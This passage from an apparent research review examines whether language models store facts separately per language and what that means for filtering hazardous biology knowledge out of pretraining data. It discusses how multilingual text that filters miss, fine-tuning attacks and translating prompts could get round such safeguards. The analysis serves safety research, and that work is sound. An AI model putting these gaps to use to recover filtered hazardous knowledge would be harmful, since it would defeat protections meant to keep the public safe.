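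These studies mostly describe older models. Ifergan and colleagues' models date from 2022 and 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters. Edits made in English have since also proved weaker in distant languages in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The 2025 studies *Lost in Multilinguality* and *Paths Not Taken* also support the idea that models can recall a fact through a process shared across languages and then fail to express it in the right language. Neither the older nor the newer work shows how the largest current models store facts.

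A more basic problem is that these studies don't control the models' pretraining data. If editing a fact in English doesn't change the model's answers in Hindi, the model may have stored the fact a second time from Hindi text, or it may have learned the fact only from English text and linked it weakly to Hindi. Searching Wikipedia gives a rough indication of which happened, but only pretraining runs that control which languages the fact appears in can rule out either explanation.

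## Pretraining runs that control the language of each fact

The most direct way to test how a model stores facts is to pretrain it from scratch and control the language in which each fact appears, because researchers can then observe storage as it forms. Unlearning and editing instead alter a model that is already trained. In a controlled run, researchers choose how often a fact appears in Arabic and in English, then measure how much the Arabic text improves the model's answers to English questions about it. The improvement should be substantial if both languages use one record of the fact, and close to zero if each has its own copy.

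### What an Arabic text is worth in English

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text of bilingual models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters. One fact was that "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks." GPT-5.5-mini wrote 200 to 300 short texts per fact in each language, which stated or implied the fact in the style of advertisements, news items or forum replies. The rest of the training text was half English and half Arabic or Russian. The Arabic corpus was a translation of the English one, but no document appeared in both languages.

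The facts fell into 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in the first language and in the second. After training, the models answered five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language. Gaber and colleagues then fitted a straight-line model to the accuracy on questions in language $A$:

$$\text{acc}_A(f) = c + \beta_A N_A(f) + \beta_B N_B(f) + \varepsilon$$

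Here $N_A(f)$ and $N_B(f)$ are the number of exposures to fact $f$ in each language, $c$ is the predicted accuracy with no exposures, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. One more exposure in language $A$ raises accuracy by $\beta_A$, and one more in language $B$ raises it by $\beta_B$. An exposure in $B$ is therefore worth $\beta_B/\beta_A$ exposures in $A$, which gives the score:

$$\text{CL}_{\text{eq}} = 100 \times \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}$$

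A score of 100% means the language of the text makes no difference, and 0% means text in the other language does not help. The reported figure averages the two directions. It was 0.9% for English and Arabic in the small model, 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in the 7-billion-parameter model.

According to the fitted slopes for the small model, 1,000 English exposures raised accuracy on English questions by about 49 percentage points, while 1,000 Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The bilingual model did predict English text slightly better than a model trained only on the English half, so the Arabic text helped it with English in general but not with answering English questions about the facts.

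It is unclear whether the larger model really did better. The 95% confidence interval for the small model's 0.9% runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, and each score comes from a single training run. Gaber and colleagues say that scale reduces the problem, but also warn against drawing conclusions from differences of a few percentage points.

These results are stronger evidence for separate copies than a failure to answer in one language would be. If the Arabic text had created a record that the model could not access from English questions, a few English exposures might have been enough to make it accessible. Facts with many Arabic exposures would then have needed less English text than the others, and the Arabic slope would have been clearly positive. This argument assumes that making an existing record accessible takes less training than learning the fact from scratch, which is plausible but untested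 here.

Two remedies from earlier research barely helped. Replacing some words with their translations during training gave a score of 2.2% at best, and training the model to form similar representations of matching Arabic and English passages gave 2.5%.

### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in script, grammar, vocabulary and much else, so the near-zero score doesn't show which difference caused it. To isolate one difference, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that shared no tokens. They doubled the vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and token number $t$ in the first copy became token $t+V$ in the second. Both copies had the same grammar, and their words were split into tokens in the same places. But the models started with no information linking the two tokens for "spice".

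They then restored some of the connection in various ways. One was to tie part of each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. With 20% tying, a fifth of the numbers for "spice" are identical in both copies throughout training. Scores in the table are for the small model unless noted.

| How the two copies of English were related | Score |
|---|---|
| No shared tokens | −2.6% |
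| No shared tokens, 7-billion-parameter model | −1.5% |
| No shared tokens, but both copies contain the same texts | −0.1% |
| 20% of each embedding tied | 8.6% |
| 50% of each embedding tied | 82.7% |
| 90% of each embedding tied | 95.8% |
| Identical embeddings at the start, free to change | 78.6% |
| The 2% most frequent tokens shared | 59.9% |
| All tokens shared, but with different meanings in each copy | −2.6% |

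The scores just below zero are noise around zero. Separate tokens alone therefore stopped facts from transferring, even between two copies of the same language, and the larger model did no better. The score rose from 8.6% at 20% tying to 82.7% at 50%, with no runs in between to show how sudden the change was.

The frequency of the shared tokens also matters. Sharing 8% of the vocabulary gave a score of 66.9% when those tokens made up 69% of running text, but 51.7% when they made up 47%. Ifergan and colleagues suspect that tokens help explain the script effects in editing. This result fits their suspicion, since English shares many more tokens with French than with Russian.

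The model had learned much the same structure for each copy. A single linear transformation could bring many of the second copy's embeddings close to their counterparts in the first, but training had not aligned them. Similar internal structure in two languages is therefore weak evidence that the model stores facts in a form shared between them.

*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* reports related results from independent experiments with duplicated vocabularies, which measured how well models predict text rather than how many facts they recall. A model with about a billion parameters learned to translate between two copies of English almost perfectly, but translation pairs did not make it any better at using what it learned from one copy to predict the other. With eight copies, pairs helped only when they made up half the training data. A model could fully share what it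 learned across copies if it started with identical embeddings for matching tokens, so a shared solution was possible, but ordinary training did not find it.

The same work includes models trained on real English and Chinese text from Wikipedia. These predicted text only slightly better than models with completely separate vocabularies for the two languages. The models were small and undertrained, and most results come from single runs, so the results are weak evidence about models trained on trillions of tokens.

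### Giving Arabic words English tokens

If separate tokens cause the problem, giving Arabic the same tokens as English should reduce it. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent from a dictionary and kept the Arabic grammar and word order. A sentence meaning "The disjoint languages failed to share knowledge" became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". They added numbers to distinguish Arabic words with the same translation, so a program can convert the text back to Arabic.

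| Languages and model | Ordinary text | Word-wise translation |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic, 360 million parameters | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English and Arabic, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian, 360 million parameters | 1.9% | 23.3% |

The meaning of the tokens was essential. The Arabic score was 12.6%, but shuffling the dictionary reduced it to 3.0%, and merely spelling Arabic in Latin letters reduced it to −0.3%. So a shared alphabet is not enough for two languages with few related words.

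The rise from 0.9% to 12.6% is a difference of 11.7 points (confidence interval 7.5 to 16.1). This difference is more informative than the 14-fold improvement Gaber and colleagues report, because a ratio means little when the starting value could be zero.

It would also be a mistake to conclude that an Arabic exposure was now worth an eighth of an English one. Accuracy rises steeply over the first exposures and then levels off, which a straight line cannot capture. Gaber and colleagues also fitted a curve:

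$$\text{acc}_A(f) = a\log\left(N_A(f) + \rho N_B(f) + 1\right) + b$$

Here $\rho$ is the worth of one foreign exposure. The curve fits better than the line and gives a $\rho$ of only 0.49% for word-wise translation. Gaber and colleagues consider this estimate less reliable, though, because $a$, $b$ and $\rho$ can partly compensate for one another. The two results are compatible, since a true $\rho$ of 0.49% would produce a straight-line score of about 11% on this grid of exposures.

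At that rate, 1,000 Arabic exposures have about the same effect as five English ones. For a fact that the model has never seen in English, the curve still gives them about a quarter of the improvement that 1,000 English exposures would bring ($\log(5.9)/\log(1001)$).

Most of the gap between Arabic and English remained even with shared tokens. Tying half of each embedding had a large effect between the two copies of English, but gave a score of only 1.7% between English and word-wise translated Arabic. Separate tokens are therefore enough to cause separate storage in these models, but they are not the only cause.

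Unfamiliar names may also contribute to the failure. The model read "Arqous" in Arabic script and had to recognize it in Latin letters, with no text connecting the two spellings, so it might not have realized that both names referred to the same spice. The dictionary presumably lacks invented names too, so word-wise translation would only spell them out letter by letter. To check whether names were the problem, Gaber and colleagues repeated the main experiments with invented facts about people with common first and last names. The scores were similar, at 1.3% for ordinary Arabic and 8.7% after word-wise translation. Unfamiliar names are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failure, although these estimates are noisier.

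### When small models merge languages

Facts transferred much better in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, where names and answers were the same in both languages. The experiments trained models with about 2 million parameters on pairs of artificial languages. Each language consisted of sentence templates made of random words. The facts were people's places and years of birth and death. The training data stated up to 30% of the facts in both languages and the rest in only one.

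All the models recalled more than 99% of the facts in the language they learned them in. In the other language, recall ranged from 40% to 100%. Guessing would be right at most about 5% of the time, since there were 100 possible cities and at least 20 possible years.

To see why the models differed, the researchers compared the internal states for the same fact in the two languages:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X,Y)}{\text{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

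The numerator is the average similarity between states for a fact worded in language $X$ and states for the same fact in language $Y$. The denominator is the average similarity between different wordings within one language. A value near 1 means changing the language affects the state no more than rewording the sentence does. This score had a correlation of 0.97 with recall in the other language.

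The models that transferred poorly went through an early phase in which they grouped sentences by language more than by meaning. This was more likely when the language was easier to recognize and when it revealed more about the answer. Spanish text, for example, mentions Spanish cities more often, so a model can improve its predictions by detecting the language before it has learned any individual fact.

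The researchers changed each property separately. Facts transferred better when every city and year appeared equally often in both languages, even if no fact appeared in both. They also transferred better when the model read single characters instead of whole words, which made the languages harder to tell apart. Writing one language in capitals and the other in lowercase removed part of that benefit. Training on ten times as many facts, or for ten times as long, did not improve transfer.

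Stating the same fact in both languages can therefore help in two ways. The model learns that fact in the second language, and the language of other questions becomes a less useful clue to their answers.

One model transferred years perfectly but not cities, although it recalled both perfectly in the original language. A single model can therefore share some kinds of facts between languages without sharing others.

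Hiding the language may not be enough to make facts transfer in a realistic model. Facts did not transfer between English and transliterated Arabic, which use the same letters, or between two copies of English with reshuffled meanings, which use exactly the same tokens. The order of the tokens may still have made the languages easy to recognize. But having some tokens with the same meaning in both languages also seems to matter, and the artificial languages always shared the names and answers.

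### Deleting facts from Persian text

Real facts are harder to control because they may appear anywhere in a large corpus. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, started with a model trained on 187 billion tokens of English text and code. They enlarged it to 572 million parameters and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to limit forgetting. They had first deleted text on 500 facts from the Persian corpus, so any remaining knowledge of those facts in Persian would have to come mainly from English.

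The model chose among the correct answer and four plausible wrong ones. For a question about a capital, the wrong answers might be the country's largest other city or the capitals of its neighbors. The last column of the table shows how much of the improvement from the full Persian corpus remained after each deletion.

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
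| None | 26.0% | 0% |
| Full corpus | 46.6% | 100% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 40.0% | 68% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% | 31% |
| Subject mentioned only in neutral sentences | 28.0% | 10% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 103% |

Deleting unrelated text made no difference, so a smaller corpus does not explain the losses. Deleting the sentences that state a fact still left much of the knowledge in place. Among facts the model got wrong in English, it answered 30% correctly in Persian, compared with 24% when the subject never appeared. Oji and colleagues suggest that it learned the facts from nearby sentences. If a Persian article names Einstein in one sentence and physics in the next, this deletion leaves both sentences in place.

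With every mention of the subject removed, accuracy was 6.4 points above the floor of 26.0%, which is only just outside the margin of error for 500 questions. The comparison between languages adds support, since the model also got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, compared with 27.5% for the English-only model.

This deletion also removes the subject's Persian name, so the model might have learned a fact but fail to recognize whom the question is about. Oji and colleagues tried to address this by putting the name back in neutral sentences, but accuracy fell further. They suspect that the repetitive sentences taught the model a shallow Persian version of the name that was not connected to what it had learned in English. Seeing the name was not enough to restore accuracy, but the model may still have had trouble matching the name across languages.

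### Whether transfer from English was "very limited"

Oji and colleagues conclude that transfer is "very limited" and that a large majority of facts learned in English fail to reach Persian. Their averages support this. Suppose the model guesses correctly 27.5% of the time when a fact has not transferred, as the English-only model did. Its accuracy of 39.9% would then mean that about 17% of the facts it got right in English had transferred:

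$$\frac{39.9 - 27.5}{100 - 27.5} \approx 0.17$$

Accuracy in Persian depended strongly on how often the English corpus mentioned a subject. It was near the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions and 46% to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. By the same calculation, about a quarter to a third of the facts about the frequently mentioned subjects had transferred.

A model trained on the full Persian corpus got 82% right for subjects with 1 million to 10 million English mentions, compared with 51% after the deletion. If guessing accounts for the same share as before, transfer from English alone provided over two fifths of what the model achieved when it also had the Persian text. "Very limited" describes transfer fairly for rare subjects and on average, but understates it for the most frequent subjects, although most facts about those did not transfer either.

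Frequency also explains much of the difference between general and Persian-related facts. Subjects of general facts, such as internationally famous people, had a median of 196,000 mentions in English, while Persian-related subjects had a median of 284. Of the facts the model knew in English, it answered 41.5% of the general ones correctly in Persian, but only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones. The English-only model scored about the same on both groups, so the Persian-related questions were not simply harder to guess.

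### Transfer early in a large training run

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed an existing model, OLMo-7B, through the first 1.7 trillion tokens of its training. They tested saved versions on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and searched the training corpus for documents that mention both the subject and the answer. A fact's frequency was by far the best predictor of recall, and its logarithm had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer.

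For each language, the researchers found the frequency threshold that best separated facts the model recalled from those it did not. The model also recalled some facts below the threshold, and the researchers attributed most of these to transfer from English. There were 209 such facts in Arabic and 384 in Catalan. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model learned more than 60% of them within its first 20,000 training steps, which made up 5% of the period studied. This fits the finding from tiny models that the early phase of training matters most.

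The number of transferred facts is probably an overestimate, because many facts below the threshold were not rare. The threshold for Arabic was 3,485 documents, so a fact that appeared in 3,000 Arabic documents could still be counted as transferred from English. Many of the facts also concerned continents or religions, which are easy to guess because there are few possible answers. In languages that share a script, the search could not always tell which language a document was in, since "France" and "Paris" look the same in English and French.

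The model's internal states are better evidence for transfer. Among low-frequency facts, the ones the model recalled had states closer to those of their English versions than the rest did. But closeness did not guarantee recall, because the states for facts the model never recalled also moved closer to English during training.

### Facts found in only one Wikipedia

Researchers cannot search or change the training data of most leading models, but they can choose facts that probably appeared in only one language. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote the 384 questions in *ECLeKTic* from Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only in the German Wikipedia. Human reviewers checked the questions and their translations into the other 11 languages.

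The transfer score is the share of facts known in the source language that the model also gives in the language of the question. It appears to include questions in the source language, for which the score is 100% by definition. The last column excludes those questions, assuming the score does include them.

| Model | Transfer score | Without the source language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 64% |
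| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 65.0% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.3% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5% | 17% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 17.2% | 10% |

Even the weakest of these models transferred some facts. Script again had a large effect. Facts transferred between Indonesian and other Latin-script languages as well as they did for the European languages in the test, even though Indonesian is unrelated to those languages. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian, but there were only 16 German questions.

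These scores are less certain than those from controlled runs. A fact without an English Wikipedia article may still appear elsewhere in English, such as in film databases that list dubbing actors, so the scores could include facts that a model read in several languages. Some answers are also easier to guess than others.

Models sometimes fail to transfer a fact between languages because they don't retrieve it, even though they have stored it. When the prompt named the source language, the transfer score of Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 62.3% to 70.0%. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompting models to explore a question through other languages improved transfer on the same benchmark in every model tested. The models must have already stored the facts they recovered this way.

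Larger models know more facts, but size helps less with transferring them between languages. In the Qwen2.5 series, transfer improved quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but making the model five times larger added only about 7 points. The models in this test date from early 2025 or before. *LiveCLKTBench* (2026), a benchmark with five languages, also found that the benefit of size diminishes and that transfer depends heavily on how different the languages are.

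### Reconciling near-zero transfer with access after fine-tuning

The near-zero scores in controlled pretraining seem to conflict with the fine-tuning experiments, in which Gemma could answer most German questions about facts it had learned only in English. The language of the answer explains part of the difference, but not Gemma's success in German. Gaber and colleagues put both the question and the answer options in the test language, and the 174-language fine-tuning benchmark also showed little transfer when both the question and the answer were translated.

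Existing connections between languages more likely explain Gemma's results. Gemma had finished pretraining and learned to relate English to German before researchers taught it about the invented authors, so it could attach the new facts to names and concepts that the two languages already shared. Gaber and colleagues' models learned their facts while they were still learning the languages. Many of their exposures to those facts therefore came before such connections could have formed. Unlike Arabic, German also shares its script and many words with English.

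The training text also matters, because ordinary web text contains translations, bilingual pages and foreign names in Latin letters, any of which could help connect languages. The controlled English and Arabic corpora had no documents in common. But translation pairs often failed to help in the duplicated-vocabulary experiments, so small models may not make much use of such text.

Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest controlled model is about the same size as Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B. The amount of training differs far more. The controlled model was trained on 140 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as the last version of OLMo-7B that Liu and colleagues tested.

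A very low rate of transfer can also add up for common facts. If an English exposure had only 0.1% of the effect of a Persian one, a million English statements of a fact would have the same effect as a thousand Persian ones. In Gaber and colleagues' single-language tests, a thousand exposures brought recall close to its ceiling. This could help explain why Oji and colleagues found almost no transfer for rare subjects and a fair amount for frequent ones. The comparison is rough because they counted mentions of a subject, not statements of a particular fact.

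A further experiment could separate the effect of existing connections from other effects. Researchers could insert one set of invented facts in Arabic at the start of a pretraining run, a second set near the end and a third during fine-tuning, then test the model on all three in English. If only the later facts transferred, the model would be storing early facts separately for each language but sharing later ones across languages. Fine-tuning experiments would then overestimate how much a model shares facts from pretraining across languages.

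## What the evidence implies for filtering training data

Filtering removes text about a hazardous fact before a model trains on it, so the model never forms a record of the fact. Unlearning changes or hides a record the model already has. If a model can still recall a fact in Turkish after unlearning, the procedure may have missed a separate Turkish record or left a shared record accessible from Turkish. Neither can happen with a fact the model never read in any language, so a failure of unlearning is not by itself evidence that filtering fails.

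Filters fail differently, by not recognizing hazardous text. If a filter catches hazardous text in English but misses it in Russian, the model still learns from the Russian text. How much of that knowledge a user can get by asking in English depends on how well knowledge transfers between languages, which controlled pretraining runs measure directly. How well unlearning transfers is a poorer guide because it also depends on how the removal procedure changed the model.

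In one experiment, filtering was harder to undo with further training than unlearning was. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from small models trained on English Wikipedia, then retrained them on biology until they predicted it as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 million tokens after unlearning with RMU and 85 million after filtering out the biology articles.

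Filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on the filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, undoing a filter that dropped whole documents took 1.5 times as many training tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method, while undoing a filter that replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder took 13 times as many.

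### Filtering biothreat text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on a larger scale, with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a proxy for that knowledge, they used the biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, which cover related but less dangerous material.

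The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. The rest, about 8% of pretraining documents, go to a small classifier that predicts whether the content is hazardous. Filtering adds less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

The strong version of the filter drops every document that the list flags, without using the classifier. The weak version does the same for most of training, but uses the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which contain more scientific text. The table shows accuracy with each version. Random guessing would score 25% on either biothreat test.

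| Training data | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, answers scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the filtered models scored each answer without seeing the others, their accuracy was close to chance. In the multiple-choice test, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had already excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but the filtered models may still have eliminated some options using the general biology they were supposed to keep.

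The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers. They report that filtering held up more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal states when it processes harmful text. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' biothreat scores no higher, which is what one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

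O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not much for an attacker who already has the equipment and expertise. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

### Which languages the tests cover

The study's main corpus is English web text, its list of terms comes from English-language papers, and its benchmark is in English. The results therefore show that filtering can work within one language, but they don't show what happens when a multilingual corpus contains the same material in Russian.

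The list would work unevenly on such a corpus. A German paper would leave the listed term "aedes albopictus", the Latin name of a mosquito, unchanged, but it would translate "immune complexes" and "viral evolution", which are also on the list. A Russian or Chinese paper would probably match even fewer terms.

Translating the list would not be enough, because one term can have several forms in another language. To delete a single fact about Einstein and physics from Persian text, Oji and colleagues had to search for two forms of his name and five of the word for physics, which made ten combinations.

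Later filtering studies leave the same gap. Rathi and Radford trained on English educational web text. They point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short passages inside English documents. A model trained on a nominally English corpus can therefore still learn from text in other languages.

Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on simple stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish itself. They varied how many of the Spanish stories the filter missed, and even a small share of missed stories noticeably improved the model's Spanish. This shows that a filter can fail even with a low miss rate, but it probably exaggerates the risk for a particular fact. Every Spanish story teaches common words and grammar, whereas a hazardous fact may appear in very few documents.

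Work on Apertus, an open multilingual model, covers more languages but doesn't test this kind of filtering. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search of Apertus's training data for harmful terms in nine languages, including Thai and Kabyle. It also warns that excerpts from a book on making chemical weapons have probably entered pretraining datasets. *Apertus* (2025) reports multilingual tests of filters applied to the fine-tuning data, but those filters removed benchmark questions and text with unsuitable licenses.

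The developers also checked a later version for military and other dual-use knowledge. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the model gave no useful information in the cases they tried, even after they disabled its refusals. Refusal training therefore cannot explain the result. But the model might be too weak to help, so the result is little evidence about filtering.

The closest available test is Lu and Koehn's false-news experiment, but they introduced the stories after pretraining, so their results may overstate how far information would spread into English from text that a filter misses.

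### Three filtered corpora

Suppose a corpus contains English and Russian text about a hazardous fact. The table shows what each storage hypothesis predicts for three ways of filtering the corpus.

| Text left after filtering | Shared storage, English question | Shared storage, Russian question | Separate copies, English question | Separate copies, Russian question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the Russian text on the fact, none of the English | Model can give the fact | Model can give the fact | Model can only guess | Model can give the fact |
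| No explicit statements, but related context in both languages | Model may infer the fact from clues in either language | Model may infer the fact from clues in either language | Model may infer the fact from English clues | Model may infer the fact from Russian clues |
| Nothing related to the fact in either language | Model can only guess | Model can only guess | Model can only guess | Model can only guess |

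The hypotheses' predictions differ most for English questions when the Russian text remains. Even then, a wrong answer in English would not prove that the model stores separate copies of the fact, because the error could arise at the output step.

The Persian deletion study shows how much related context can matter. Deleting every sentence that named both the subject and the answer removed 0.61% of the Persian corpus. Deleting every sentence that mentioned the subject removed 8.50%, about 14 times as much text, and lowered accuracy by a further 7.6 points. This further drop is more than a third of the improvement from the full Persian corpus. Since the English text remained throughout, the drop is a reasonable estimate of what the Persian context contributed.

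Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents. For the same loss of medical knowledge, it did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. This is compatible with Oji and colleagues' result because Rathi and Radford targeted all medical content, including most of the context that would help a model infer a particular medical fact, while Oji and colleagues' narrower deletion left other sentences about Einstein in place. How much of the subject a filter covers may therefore matter more than whether it removes documents or tokens.

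When the filter removes everything in both languages, the hypotheses lead to the same prediction. The model might still work out the answer from general science, or a user might supply it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biothreat questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

### What the Russian text would be worth in English

Gaber and colleagues' exchange rates give a rough idea of how much knowledge would spread if a filter missed the text in one language. They measured a rate of 0.9% for English and Arabic in the small model, which makes 1,000 foreign documents worth about 9 English ones, with a margin of error from 0 to 74. The rate in the 7-billion-parameter model was 5.9%, which makes 1,000 foreign documents worth about 59 English ones.

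These figures are easy to misread because the 5.9% rate assumes that improvement is proportional to the number of documents, which Gaber and colleagues acknowledge oversimplifies how models learn facts. The first exposures teach the most, so 59 real English documents would provide more than half the improvement that 1,000 would, not 5.9% of it.

Their logarithmic curve allows for this, though its exchange rates are less reliable. If a fact has no English text at all and one foreign document is worth $\rho$ English ones, the curve implies that 1,000 foreign documents provide this share of the improvement from 1,000 English documents:

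$$\frac{\log(1 + 1000\rho)}{\log(1001)}$$

The table compares the two methods.

| Model and method | Exchange rate | English documents that 1,000 foreign ones are worth | Share of the improvement from 1,000 English documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million parameters, straight line | 0.9% | 9 | 0.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, straight line | 5.9% | 59 | 5.9% |
| 360 million parameters, curve | 0.15% | 1.5 | 13% |
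| 7 billion parameters, curve | 0.09% | 0.9 | 9% |

The exchange rates differ by a factor of more than 60, though in all four estimates the spread into English is at most about 13%. The curve gives the lower rates but the larger effects, because a model trained on no English text about a fact gains the most from the first exposure.

A low rate can still add up over many documents, as it did for common facts in the Persian study. At the curve's rate of 0.09%, 100,000 foreign-language documents would provide about 65% of the improvement, although the experiment stopped at 1,000 exposures. Knowledge of a widely described hazard is therefore more likely to spread into English than knowledge of an obscure one.

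Applying these rates to a count of real documents would also be a mistake, because the invented documents averaged about 20 tokens and each covered a single fact. A real scientific paper is far longer and may state a fact several times.

When a model sees the data probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on a large share of scientific papers in the last stage. If a filter missed Russian papers then, the facts in them might transfer to other languages more easily, as facts taught in fine-tuning did. A developer who cannot filter every language throughout training might therefore start with the data for the last stage.

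### Reaching the fact through translation

Separate storage would limit the spread of a hazardous fact into English and might prevent users from getting it there by accident, but it would not make the model safe. The fact would remain available in Russian, and having to translate the question and the answer would barely slow down someone who was looking for it and spoke no Russian.

Storing facts separately for each language would also make English tests misleading. If English and Russian shared a stored fact, a developer could detect the hazardous Russian text from high scores on an English benchmark. If the fact were stored separately, the English scores would stay near chance and the filter would appear to have worked. Fine-tuning attacks in English could also miss the problem, because the fact stored in Russian would not help the model relearn it in English. Developers therefore need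 to test filtered models in every language with enough text to teach the hazard.

Shared storage carries a different risk, because small amounts of text in many languages could add up. Suppose a filter leaves 20 documents about a fact in each of 30 languages. If the model stored a separate copy of the fact for each language, each copy would get 20 exposures, whereas a single fully shared copy would get 600. On Gaber and colleagues' learning curve, 20 exposures produce about 44% of the improvement that 1,000 exposures produce, and 600 produce about 93%. To prevent this, a filter would have to be more thorough in each language, even if no single language contained much hazardous text.

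A method from Shilov and colleagues may provide a backup for text that a filter misses. It reserves part of the network for hazardous knowledge and deletes that part after training. Text that developers label as hazardous updates only the reserved part, and the researchers found that unlabeled text on the same subject tends to update it too. In the Spanish experiment, this method lost effectiveness more slowly than filtering did as the number of missed stories grew.

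It is unclear whether the method would work for hazardous text in a language the developers had not labeled, such as Russian. The Russian text might also update the reserved part if the model processed Russian and English biology similarly, but if the model stored them separately, the Russian knowledge could end up elsewhere and survive the deletion.

### From short facts to technical procedures

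The exchange rates come from simple invented facts, such as what a spice is made from. A dangerous technical procedure would involve many facts, and the practical skill to carry out the steps and correct mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues note that their benchmark measures factual knowledge, not the ability to cause harm. MUTE's high-school chemistry test has the same limitation.

Procedures might transfer less well than single facts because a user needs all the steps. Suppose a procedure depends on five facts that appear only in Russian, and each has a 17% chance of transferring to English. That figure is the average estimated earlier for transfer from English to Persian. If the chances were independent, all five facts would transfer about once in 7,000 cases.

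That calculation probably makes procedures look safer than they are. Facts from the same documents are likely to transfer or fail to transfer together, and a user may be able to find a missing step elsewhere. Many of the steps may also be standard techniques that English textbooks explain and that a filter would be designed to keep. If only one hazardous fact were missing in English, the chance of transfer would be 17% again.

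Facts in technical writing may also transfer between languages better than the invented facts did, because Russian and English papers often use the same formulas, numbers and abbreviations. In the controlled runs, tokens with the same meaning in both languages helped facts transfer. However, general skills do not necessarily transfer well. Gaber and colleagues cite earlier findings that models have trouble using mathematical reasoning and coding skills outside their main training language.

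Rathi and Radford's medical study gives the best evidence that filtering can work on more than isolated facts. After token filtering, their largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. They predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. Researchers could test whether this protection extends across languages by repeating the experiment with Russian medical text left in the corpus, then testing the models on both exam questions and multi-step procedures in English and Russian.

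Even if such a test found that a model stores knowledge separately by language, a user could combine it. The model might know a hazardous fact only in Russian but have its strongest practical skills in English. The user could ask for the fact in Russian, translate it and include it in an English prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' results with passages supplied in the prompt suggest that filtering alone would not stop the model from using the fact.
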